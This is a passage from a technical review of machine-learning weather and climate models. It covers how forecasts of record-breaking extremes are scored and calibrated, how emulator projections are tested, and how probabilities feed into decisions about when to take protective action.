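Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison with HRES was unfair. A network trained on squared error, such as GraphCast, predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi train on absolute error, which pushes them towards the median, though the mean and median are the same for a bell curve. If tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of breaking a record of 40 °C, the mean is usually below 40 °C, and a forecast of 38 °C may be exactly right as a prediction of the mean. HRES simulates a single outcome, which may overshoot a record or miss it.

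The size of this effect is easy to work out for bell curves. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of temperature around normal, and $E$ a forecast's mean squared error over all days. On days when the temperature turns out to be $y$ degrees above normal, a perfect conditional-mean forecast is too cool by

$$\frac{E}{\sigma^2}\,y$$

on average. A single run that varies as much as the real weather is too cool by only half as much for the same $E$:

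$$\frac{E}{2\sigma^2}\,y$$

Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and both forecasts have a typical error of 1.5 °C over all days. On days 12 °C above normal, the conditional-mean forecast is on average 1.7 °C too cool, with a typical error of 2.2 °C. The single run is on average 0.8 °C too cool, with a typical error of 1.7 °C. The shortfall grows in proportion to $y$, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a soft cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally, without assuming bell curves, that a perfect forecast of the mean underestimates outcomes selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

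By these formulas, a network underestimates records less than HRES does only if its error over all days is at least 29% smaller. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser 1.5° grid, scoring every system against the same reference, and found results that fit this rule. The table shows typical errors two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind. All records come from ERA5.

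| Quantity and reference | GraphCast, all days | HRES, all days | GraphCast, records | HRES, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 2.27 |
| Heat, HRES-fc0 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Wind, ERA5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| Wind, HRES-fc0 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.16 |

The first row is the only one where GraphCast's error over all days was at least 29% smaller than HRES's, and the only one where it did better on records. In the most informative case, wind, GraphCast was better than HRES on ordinary days and worse on records, with one reference for both. A perfect forecast of the mean could show the same reversal, so the reversal can't establish that GraphCast has difficulty extrapolating, though it doesn't rule that out.

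Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting cases by forecast should, if anything, favour a network that predicts the conditional mean. HRES still had smaller errors, so the choice of cases is less likely to explain its advantage, though the sample was much smaller than the full set of records. Van Velthoven and colleagues, using a coarser grid, found the same for heat when they scored forecasts against HRES-fc0, but the opposite when they scored them against ERA5.

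### Selection also lowers the coverage of perfect intervals

Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts the evaluation of ensembles. Suppose the predictable and unpredictable parts of a temperature have equal variance, and a perfect forecaster knows the first part exactly and the distribution of the second. The forecaster's 90% intervals cover 90% of all observations, but only about 60% of those that exceed the 95th percentile of past weather. On most of these hot days the unpredictable part was also warmer than average, which puts the observation near the top of its interval or above it.

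The figure depends on how much of the weather is predictable. These values assume bell curves.

| Unpredictable share of the variance | Coverage of a perfect 90% interval, all days | Same, days above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

Asch and colleagues selected days this way when they found lower coverage in extreme weather. Most of their forecasts were for five days ahead, when much of the rain is unpredictable, so even a perfect system could miss a large share of the wettest days. This may partly explain why their correction hardly helped with extreme rain. The table is only a rough guide here, because rain doesn't follow a bell curve.

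Widening the intervals until they covered 90% of the extreme days would be a mistake. Nobody knows in advance which days those will be, so the wider intervals would also apply to days that looked the same beforehand but turned out ordinary. A better check is to compare the measured coverage with what a perfect ensemble would achieve. An analyst can estimate the latter by treating one member as if it were the observation, keeping the days when that member passes the threshold, and counting how often the other members' interval contains it. If the measured coverage is lower than this estimate, the difference is due to a fault in the forecasts.

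### Scores that keep every day

A sound score for extremes sets its threshold in advance and counts every day, including days when a forecast record didn't occur. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by adding up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen temperature $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Raising every ensemble member and observation below $t$ to $t$, then calculating the ordinary CRPS, gives the same result. If $t$ is the record of 40 °C, a single forecast of 42 °C scores 1 if the temperature reaches 43 °C and 2 if it reaches only 37 °C, a false alarm. A forecast of 38 °C scores 3 if the temperature reaches 43 °C and 0 if it reaches 37 °C. The score is proper, so a forecaster can't expect to improve it by exaggerating the chance of extremes.

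Like the CRPS, it mixes accuracy with calibration. Tail calibration is a separate check with two parts. First, values above $t$ should occur as often as the forecasts imply. Second, when such a value does occur, it should be a typical draw from the part of the forecast above $t$. If $F_t$ is that part, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, then

$$F_t(y) = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all days with $y>t$. For example, if a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 40 °C and a 2% chance of more than 42 °C, an observation of 42 °C has the value 0.8. This check is fair to a perfect forecaster even though it uses only extreme days, because it cuts off the forecast at the same threshold as the observations.

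### How much single forecasts know about extremes

The threshold-weighted score also works for single forecasts once they are converted to probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* does this for the three networks and HRES, using forecasts for 2020. For each place and lead time, it fits the set of distributions with the best average CRPS, requiring only that a higher forecast never lower the probability of high values. The resulting score for extremes is called the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. It measures only whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, so it does not penalize a network for record forecasts that are too mild.

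On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time from one to ten days. The ranking of the systems also barely changed between ordinary weather and records, whereas a cap would have caused a sudden loss of skill on records.

The word "potential" matters because the analysts fitted the distributions to the same days they scored. When they fitted the method to earlier years instead, it gave every record a probability of zero, because its distributions contain only values that have already occurred. The networks' forecasts contain useful information about records, but this method can't turn that information into usable probabilities in advance.

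The same group also tested operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, Microsoft's network, on data from 2022. All three started from the same analyses as HRES and used the same reference. HRES did best when the group looked only at observed records. Under the potential score, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently beyond them. The networks' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The group traced the differences in ranking mainly to miscalibration, which past data can help to correct.

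### Ensemble networks on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues then tested networks that forecast a range of possible outcomes. They compared operational GenCast (56 members) and WeatherNext 2 (64) with ECMWF's physics ensemble (50), using forecasts issued at 00 UTC throughout 2022 for up to five days ahead. Because weather services rarely use raw output, they also corrected the physics ensemble with EMOS, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They defined records as temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 and checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0.

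The table gives improvements over the raw physics ensemble three days ahead, except that the share of records above every ensemble member covers all lead times from 12 hours to five days. The last column is the occurrence ratio, the number of records that the forecast probabilities imply divided by the number observed. A ratio above 1 means a system forecasts records too often. Wessel and colleagues divide the other way round, so these ratios are the inverse of theirs.

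| System | CRPS, all days | Brier score, hottest 10% | Brier score, records | Records above every member | Forecast records / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble, raw | – | – | – | 39–45% | 0.68 |
| Physics ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 11% | 14% | 9–16% | 1.39 |
| Operational GenCast | 17% | 16% | 21% | 11–21% | about 1.05 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 23% | 24% | 9–17% | 1.03 |

Both networks' advantage over the physics ensemble held or grew as the threshold rose from hot days to records, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gave nearly the same result. The advantage shrank from about 30% at 12 hours ahead to 14–18% at five days, and it was larger by day than by night. The networks also beat the physics ensemble for records on every continent, though operational GenCast's advantage fell to 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

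The occurrence ratios matter most to anyone who uses the probabilities. The raw physics ensemble's probabilities implied only about two thirds of the records that occurred, while the networks' probabilities were within a few percent of the actual number. The networks also passed the second part of the tail calibration test, so the temperatures they gave for records were about right too. EMOS forecast 39% too many records, probably because its bell curve gives too much probability to very high temperatures. Overforecasting also gave it one of the lowest shares of missed records, so that share can't serve as a score on its own.

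With a perfect 50-member ensemble, observations should exceed every member about 2% of the time over all days. Among observations above the 95th percentile, that share rises to about 19% in the example with equal predictable and unpredictable parts. The networks' share of 9% to 21% for records is therefore no evidence of a fault. The physics ensemble's share on the same records was much higher, at 39% to 45%, which together with its low occurrence ratio suggests that it was too cool and too narrow.

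One example is London on 19 July 2022, when the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C. Four and a half days ahead, all the systems gave similar forecasts. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a lower temperature than occurred, while both networks still gave the observed temperature substantial probability. In Brussels, though, the networks' first forecasts were too hot.

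Wessel and colleagues found that HRES lay above the physics ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record cases, and they attribute this to a single run not being pulled towards the average. Their data don't fully support that explanation. If HRES were just another plausible outcome, it would lie above the mean in about half of all cases, whatever the real weather did. HRES more likely resembled the reference because both come from the same model on the same fine grid, while the ensemble ran on a coarser one in 2022. The main comparison doesn't depend on this explanation.

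### Far beyond the old record

A narrowly broken record is a mild test of extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold step by step. They measured the distance beyond the record in standard deviations of the month's highest temperature from year to year. If a place's July record is 36 °C and the standard deviation of its hottest July reading is 1.5 °C, two standard deviations beyond the record is 39 °C.

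They tested four ensemble networks on forecasts for 2022, two to ten days ahead, over land on a 1.5° grid, with ERA5 from 1979 to 2021 as the baseline. The networks were WeatherNext 2, U-Cast, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini. ArchesWeatherGen is a French network that generates forecasts from noise, much as diffusion does. GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, and its results are weak evidence of how the full model performs. The table shows how much better each network's threshold-weighted CRPS was than the physics ensemble's, both scored against ERA5. Negative values mean the network was worse.

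| Threshold | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the record | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Heat, two units beyond | 55% to 62% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, at the record | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Cold, two units beyond | 20% to 42% | −4% or better |
| Wind, at the record, without GenCast-mini | 16% to 19% | positive |
| Wind, at the record, GenCast-mini | −29% | negative |

The networks' advantage for heat grew with distance beyond the old record, whereas a cap would have made it shrink. Their advantage for wind was smaller and less dependable. ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics ensemble at every distance beyond the record and every lead time, but WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast both fell about 5% behind it at ten days for winds two units beyond the record. Zhang and colleagues had also found a wind deficit in single-forecast networks, so the case for caution about records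 is strongest for wind.

Networks that scored well still misjudged how often the rarest events occur, badly enough to mislead users who took their probabilities at face value. Van Velthoven and colleagues calculate the occurrence ratio, which is the forecast frequency of an event divided by its observed frequency. For heat two units beyond the record, two days ahead, the ratio was 8.31 for the physics ensemble, 2.52 for GenCast-mini, 2.22 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen. All four networks beat the physics ensemble on both scores, yet GenCast-mini and U-Cast forecast such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast it about a third too rarely. For wind two units beyond the record, ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2's ratio was 5.32.

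The physics ensemble's ratio of 8.31 is hard to compare with its 0.68 in the study by Wessel and colleagues, because the two figures are based on different thresholds, grids and references. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that a system with a slightly different climate from ERA5's will cross thresholds based on ERA5 too often or too rarely. This would penalise the physics ensemble, and it may explain part of the networks' growing lead on heat.

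For heat at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. On the records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and 18% worse two units beyond the record. These two comparisons include only days when records fell, so they favour the physics ensemble, which forecasts extreme heat eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a network better forecasts the heatwaves that do occur. The results for cold spells that did occur are more encouraging. Two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 °C against 0.74 °C).

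### Weather unlike anything in the training data

A neural network trained on global data may have learned from weather that breaks records in one place but is common in another. For example, 40 °C was unprecedented in London, but the training data included many such temperatures in Spain. To test how networks perform without such examples, researchers have to remove them from the training data.

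In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network on grey swans, which are physically possible events so rare that the training data contain no examples. They retrained Nvidia's FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It forecast everyday weather as well as before but could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill for the strongest storms there. It had evidently learned from strong storms in other oceans rather than extrapolating from weak ones.

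In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. GraphCast predicted the storm well, although it had no precedent in the region's training data. They attribute this to translocation, meaning that the network applied what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the world.

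If they are right, the networks are limited by the most extreme weather anywhere in their training data, and most local records are well within that limit. A network could forecast thousands of local heat records well and still fail on a cyclone stronger than any on record. However, neither study tested calibration, and results from an experiment on one network that produces single forecasts may not apply to the newer ensembles.

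Recent ensemble networks do well on the cyclones that have occurred. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational networks' CRPS advantage over ECMWF's physics ensemble was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, their storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's, even though Google had fine-tuned the networks on HRES-fc0. ERA5's 31 km boxes smooth out the core of a cyclone, so the networks probably make the strongest storms too weak. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier studies for a talk in May 2026 and similarly noted that single-forecast networks predicted cyclones' tracks better than HRES but had larger errors in their strength than physics-based forecasts.

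### What one year of heat data cannot settle

Both tests of ensemble networks on heat records use 2022, because few archives cover the same year for every system. Wessel and colleagues give a 90% range of 23% to 26% for WeatherNext 2's advantage on records. They resampled five-day blocks of 2022, so the range measures how much the result depends on particular weeks of that year, not how much it would change in another year. That year was also the third in a row with La Niña, the cool phase of the tropical Pacific, and there were few heat records near the equator.

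The number of independent events is much smaller than the number of records. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases of heat at two units beyond the record. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so several may belong to the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2's ratio of 0.68 means that about 19 cases were expected and 28 observed. Chance could easily produce that gap if the cases came in clusters, but it can't explain the physics ensemble's ratio of 8.31, which implies more than 200 expected cases. Only four cases remained at two and a half units, and none at three.

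The data therefore can't show how well the networks would forecast an event like the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada, which broke some local records by as much as 5 °C. HRES forecast that event better than the single-forecast networks did. The heatwave can't be used to test the version of WeatherNext 2 in these studies, because that version trained on data up to the end of 2021. Some of the records in the study by Wessel and colleagues may also not have exceeded the temperatures in the network's training data. Their baseline ends in 2017, so a 2022 temperature could be a record by their definition and still be lower than one from 2019 or 2021 that was in the training data.

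Temperature is also the easiest of these quantities to test, because it varies smoothly and gives large samples. Neither study scored extreme rain or cyclones, which are rarer and more local. Zhang and Engelke told Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that they were testing ensemble networks themselves and suspected they would find similar limits. Retraining an ensemble network without the worst heatwaves and then measuring its tail calibration on them, similar to the cyclone experiment, would test extrapolation more directly than another year of records.

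## Climate projections that cannot be checked in time

Forecasters can check a forecast of even a record-breaking heatwave within days, but nobody can score a projection for 2081–2100 until the end of the century. Conformal corrections cannot help because they need prompt observations. Researchers therefore test climate emulators (networks that imitate a climate model or the recorded climate with little computation) on substitutes for the future climate.

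### One Earth, one outcome

Scientists can test a 90% range for global warming by 2081–2100 only once, while forecasters can test their 90% intervals for the next day's temperature every day. One outcome can't show whether such warming ranges are right nine times in ten. Even that one test will be imperfect, because the range assumes a path of emissions that the world will not follow exactly.

The 90% is therefore a judgement based on evidence, not a measured frequency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets its warming ranges this way. *GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IPCC combined evidence from ancient climates, observations, physical understanding and climate models.

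Daily weather in a future climate will supply more data, but less evidence than the number of days suggests, because any error in the projected warming affects them all. Suppose a projection gives each July day in a town a 10% chance of passing 40 °C in 2081–2100, a period with 620 July days. Assuming July highs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the true chance is 15% if the town warms by 1 °C more than projected, and 6% if it warms by 1 °C less.

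The future climate also lies outside the training data, as McNeall of the Met Office points out. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two minimum requirements for networks in climate modelling. Influences such as greenhouse gases and aerosols must enter the network explicitly enough for researchers to vary each one independently. Researchers must also stress-test the network in conditions outside its training data, including extremes and histories that never happened.

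### Emissions, response and natural variability

Future emissions depend mostly on human choices, so scientists usually describe them with scenarios, without assigning probabilities. Meinshausen and colleagues used their emulator, GCMagicc, to project warming by 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900. Projected warming ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 °C across the scenarios used with CMIP6, and from 1.2 to 4.2 °C across the main scenarios for the next round, CMIP7. The top of the range fell by almost 2 °C mainly because the new set leaves out the highest emission paths, which current policies have made implausible, and not because scientists became more certain about how the climate responds.

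Even when emissions are fixed, the climate's response remains uncertain because models represent clouds and other small-scale processes differently, and so disagree about how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas causes. Natural variability also makes runs of the same model differ, just as chaos makes weather forecasts diverge. For a given scenario, the total variance is the sum of the variance from model disagreement and the variance from natural variability, as with model and weather uncertainty in a weather forecast.

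Meinshausen and colleagues compared 799 pairs of runs, each from the same model, and found that end-of-century warming differed within pairs with a standard deviation of 0.24 °C. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 °C for a single run. The IPCC's 90% range for SSP5-8.5, the scenario with the highest emissions, is 2.4 °C wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 °C. Natural variability therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance of global warming averaged over twenty years, though its share is much larger for a single year in a single town.

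Emulators mainly help estimate natural variability. GCMagicc simulates a century of monthly weather in about a minute and a half on eight processor cores, so users can generate hundreds of runs and count rare events. But every run of an emulator that imitates one climate model has roughly that model's response to greenhouse gases.

### Why the spread of CMIP6 models is not a probability

The share of climate models that warm by less than 5 °C in a scenario would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of staying below 5 °C if the models were independent random draws from a population that included the Earth. Under that assumption, if 29 of 32 models warmed by less than 5 °C, the estimated chance would be 91%.

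Each research group submits to CMIP6 the climate model it considers best, and nobody chooses the collection to cover the range of plausible responses. The models are therefore not a random sample, and their projections may cluster more closely than the evidence justifies. However, some CMIP6 models warm more than other evidence supports, which scientists call the "hot model" problem. Under high-emission scenarios, the middle and top of the CMIP6 range are up to a degree warmer than those of the IPCC's range.

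The models are not independent either, because groups share code and publish several versions of the same model. Meinshausen and colleagues sorted their 32 models into 13 families. The EC-Earth and GISS families have five models each, so together they make up 31% of the models but only 15% of the families.

Because the models share code, their range is less trustworthy than that of the same number of independent models. If the Earth were one more independent draw from the same population, its warming would have a $2/(N+1)$ chance of falling outside the full range of $N$ models, or 6% for 32 models and 14% for 13. Errors common to all the models would raise that chance.

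Estimates of regional risk can differ widely between models. Meinshausen and colleagues used GCMagicc and three climate models with many runs each to estimate the probability of a drought at least as severe as Iran's in 2021–2025, assuming moderate emissions.

| Model | 2021–2025 | 2041–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| CanESM5 | 44% | 91% |
| GISS-E2-1-G | 14% | 50% |
| MIROC6 | 2% | 25% |
| GCMagicc | 29% | 75% |

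For 2041–2060, GCMagicc's probability has a range of 58% to 91%. This range shows only how the probability changes with which of the 60 observed months sets the drought threshold, not the full uncertainty. The results for two of the three climate models lie outside it.

### Treating a climate model as the Earth

Researchers can test an emulator by treating one climate model as the real world. They train the emulator on that model's past, project its future, and compare the projection with the future the model simulated.

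Meinshausen and colleagues trained an emulator only on ERA5 to avoid the biases of climate models. Its range of future warming was fairly narrow, but they warn that this could be mistaken for a real reduction in uncertainty. They tested the same design by training it on the historical run of each climate model in turn, and its projections missed those models' own futures by considerable margins. Adding these errors to the ERA5 projection produced a range about as wide as the IPCC's.

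They also tested a reduced version of the emulator by withholding whole families of models:

1. Train it on ERA5, on 12 of the 13 families, and on only the historical runs of the remaining family.
2. Project the remaining family's warming and record the errors.
3. Repeat this for every family and pool the errors.
4. Take the warming projections of an emulator trained only on ERA5, and add a randomly drawn error to each of 2,000 samples.

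The resulting 90% range was about 2.3 °C wide in every scenario. It was wider than the IPCC's range in every scenario that has one except SSP5-8.5, where it was 2.32 °C wide and the IPCC's was 2.40 °C.

Meinshausen and colleagues tested whether the emulator could justify a narrower range than the IPCC's, and they conclude that it can't. They present this result as a limitation, not as a constrained projection. ERA5 remained in the training data, so the errors measure how well the emulator handles an unfamiliar climate model, not how well it would predict the real world without training on real-world data. Pooling the errors also gives the range the same width in every scenario. In the lowest scenario, SSP1-1.9, the range starts at 0.71 °C, less than the warming that has already happened. The method also counts some random variation twice, which makes the range too wide.

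The test may, however, understate the errors for some models. The team defined families by the first four letters of the models' names, which puts UKESM1 and HadGEM3 in different families although UKESM1 is built on HadGEM3. When one of them is withheld, a close relative stays in the training data.

The released version of GCMagicc therefore takes its global warming from MAGICC, a simple physical climate model calibrated to the IPCC's assessment. The team built GCMagicc's warming range to match the IPCC's, so the agreement is not independent evidence for either.

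The team tested GCMagicc's regional patterns against climate models on a scenario withheld from training. GCMagicc matched a target model's averages and seasonal cycles far better than another climate model would. Its estimate of El Niño's effect on rainfall was typically further from the target than a randomly chosen model's. The withheld scenario lies between scenarios used in training, so the comparison did not test extrapolation.

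### Testing on a warmer simulation

Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, tested whether a correction learned from the past still works in a much warmer climate. They pre-trained a diffusion network on past and future simulations from a coarse climate model, MPI-ESM1-2-LR, which produces too little heavy rain. They then fine-tuned it on a single 1950–2015 run of a high-resolution model, CESM-HR, which stood in for reality. They limited fine-tuning to 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 in pre-training, so that the network would keep what it had learned about warming.

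The test period was 2080–2100 under very high emissions. By then CESM-HR is more than 3 °C warmer than in its historical period, and the wettest day of the year brings about 30% more rain. The fine-tuned network reproduced the distribution of daily rain over land, including the heaviest amounts, although it was not trained on any future data from CESM-HR. In the tropics, the network's rain on the wettest day increased by 7.7% per degree of warming, compared with 6.6% in CESM-HR and 3% in the coarse model.

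After the correction, the map of where heavy rain increases most still came largely from the coarse model. The network's maps were also speckled, with errors of up to 10% in extreme rain at individual grid cells, so its results are more useful for regions than for towns.

This test is good evidence that a correction to rainfall can still work after several degrees of warming. However, it covers only one pair of climate models. It also leaves out uncertainty about how much the planet will warm, because the network receives the global temperature as an input.

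Bouabid and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on ERA5 instead. The projected increases in the frequency of rare, extreme rain were often at or above the top of CMIP6's 90% range. If those projections are right, the CMIP6 range is too low for these events. However, ERA5's rain comes from short physics forecasts, and the historical record is too noisy to determine how fast extreme rain increases with warming.

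### Using seasons as a substitute for warming

Seasons can be used to test networks on real data, because summer differs from winter as a warmer climate differs from today's, while the laws of physics stay the same. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that still works when the season changes also works when the climate changes.

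Researchers drew up 200 designs for small networks that estimate a month's rainfall at a place from the temperature, the moisture, and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface there. They trained two copies of each design on ERA5 data. For the season test, they trained one copy on the cooler season of all years and tested it on the warmer season. For the climate test, they trained the other on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of the four regions, designs with larger errors in the season test also had significantly larger errors in the climate test. The relationship was unreliable where climate change was too weak to separate good designs from bad ones.

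The correlation may partly reflect the overall quality of each network, since a poorly trained network does badly on everything. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues removed the designs with the worst training errors, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem. Four decades of past warming are also a much milder test than the several degrees projected under high emissions.

They then applied the season test to seven network designs that replace the calculation of clouds and other small-scale processes inside a climate model. To allow for some seasons being harder to predict than others, they divided the error of a network trained on season $i$ and tested on season $j$ by the error of one trained on season $j$ itself:

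$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{L(f_i(X_j))}{L(f_j(X_j))}$$

Here $L$ is the average error, $f_i$ is the network trained on season $i$, and $X_j$ is the data from season $j$. Across 1,008 tests, the ratio generally rose as the seasons became more different. For sunlight and heat radiation reaching the surface, a physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy in other seasons but was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. Separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies fell in between, more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula.

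All these tests measure errors, not calibration. The same design could test uncertainty, for example by training an ensemble network on winters and measuring the coverage of its intervals in summer. Testing across seasons also can't show whether a network responds correctly to greenhouse gases, since greenhouse gas concentrations change little between January and July.

### Adding local detail

Most climate emulators work on coarse grids, so developers often add a downscaling network that turns a coarse map into a fine one. *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents two diffusion methods trained on ERA5 to refine maps from about 300 km to 28 km. The direct method learns from pairs of coarse and fine maps. The steered method learns only what fine maps look like, then steers its output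 towards the coarse map while generating. The paper tests both methods on coarsened ERA5 maps and on maps from an emulator called LUCIE. The table gives the methods' spread-skill ratios, for which 1 is ideal.

| Method and input | Temperature | East–west wind | North–south wind | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ERA5 | 0.556 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.239 |
| Steered, ERA5 | 0.599 | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.302 |
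| Direct, emulator | 0.700 | 0.229 | 0.473 | 0.583 |
| Steered, emulator | 0.108 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.418 |

Every combination was overconfident, even with ERA5 as input. In the worst case, for temperature, the spread was about a ninth of the error (a ratio of 0.108). If the errors were normally distributed, a 90% interval would cover only 14% of outcomes.

The direct method's ratio for temperature rose when the input changed from ERA5 to the emulator, so not every result got worse. The two settings are probably not comparable, though. With emulator input, the direct method's CRPS for north–south wind was 0.47 m/s, less than a third of its value with ERA5 input. LUCIE runs freely, so its weather on a given date is unrelated to the real weather, and a day-by-day CRPS should be several metres per second. The emulator figures therefore probably compare long-term averages, in which case a low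 ratio mostly reflects bias.

All the ensemble members start from the same coarse map, so their spread covers only the uncertainty about local detail. LUCIE is too warm over land, and every member inherits that error. LUCIE also simulates an unchanging climate, so these results don't include any error in the response to greenhouse gases.

### Narrowing the range with observations

The oldest way to narrow projections with observations is to look for an emergent constraint, a relationship across climate models between something measurable today and something uncertain about the future. For example, models in which melting snow strongly reduces the reflection of sunlight each spring also tend to have a strong snow effect under long-term warming. Scientists measure the spring effect in the real world and favour the long-term values that correspond to it.

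If a measured quantity and a future quantity have correlation $r$ across models, an exact measurement of the first multiplies the standard deviation of the second by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard deviation by 29%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 56%.

Shared code among models makes such correlations look stronger than they are. A correlation of 0.5 or stronger between unrelated quantities would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time among 32 independent models, and about 8% of the time among 13. A researcher who screens 20 unrelated quantities has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% test. A physical explanation proposed before the search, and a relationship that holds in models built later, are much better grounds for trust than the correlation itself.

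A recent method narrows the range far more. Immorlano, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations*, trained one diffusion network on 17 CMIP6 models and ERA5. To project the future, it combines the distribution $p_i$ learned from climate model $i$ with the distribution $p_{\text{obs}}$ learned from ERA5:

$$p_{\gamma,i} \propto p_i^{\,1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{obs}}^{\,\gamma}$$

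The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly observations shift each climate model's projection. If the distributions are bell curves of equal width, the combined centre is $(1-\gamma)$ times the model's centre plus $\gamma$ times the ERA5 centre. Suppose two models warm by 3 °C and 5 °C, and the ERA5 distribution implies 2.5 °C. With $\gamma=0.8$, the projections become 2.6 °C and 3.0 °C, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 °C to 0.4 °C.

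Immorlano and colleagues treated each of the 17 models in turn as the Earth, withheld its future after 2024, and chose the weights that best reproduced its hottest and coldest days. The weight fell from 0.94 in 2025 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in 2100, depending on the scenario. In the final projections for 2081–2100, the 90% range was 20.5% to 22.9% as wide as the original. This is close to $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight, so the narrowing comes mostly from the size of the weight rather than from evidence about which climate models are right.

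In the tests on withheld models, the typical error in annual global temperature also fell, but only by 32% to 57%. If the range shrinks by almost 80% while the errors shrink by about half, it ends up overconfident unless it was far too wide to begin with. For MIROC6, the one withheld model with published coverage, the 90% range contained the simulated temperature in only 62% to 72% of years. It would need to be 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide to contain 90% of them, assuming bell-shaped errors and no bias. Because errors in neighbouring years are related, the MIROC6 result amounts to little more than one test. For a second model, the method projected too little warming after the middle of the century.

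Immorlano and colleagues report this overconfidence and suggest choosing the weights with calibration in mind. A narrower range would be much more credible if, in tests on many withheld models, it contained their simulated futures about as often as stated. Related models would need to be withheld together. Immorlano and colleagues also point out that no test within CMIP6 can reveal an error that all its models share.

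Observations can also inform projections through an expert assessment, as in GCMagicc. Under moderate emissions, 24 CMIP6 models project that Iran will warm by 3.2 °C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.3 °C. GCMagicc, whose global warming is tied to the IPCC's assessment, projects 2.3 °C, with a range of 1.6 to 3.4 °C. This lower projection is only as reliable as that assessment, which dates from 2021. Meinshausen and colleagues mention recent research that points towards higher warming, and if the IPCC raises its range, GCMagicc's projection for Iran will rise too.

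## Using the probabilities to make decisions

A wrong probability does harm only if it leads someone to a worse choice. The same error can cause large losses for one user and none for another, depending on what protection costs and how much loss it prevents.

### When to protect

Suppose a fruit grower can run heaters tonight at a cost $C$. Without them, a frost would destroy blossom worth $L$. If frost has probability $p$, running the heaters costs $C$ whatever happens, and doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. The heaters are the cheaper choice when

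$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

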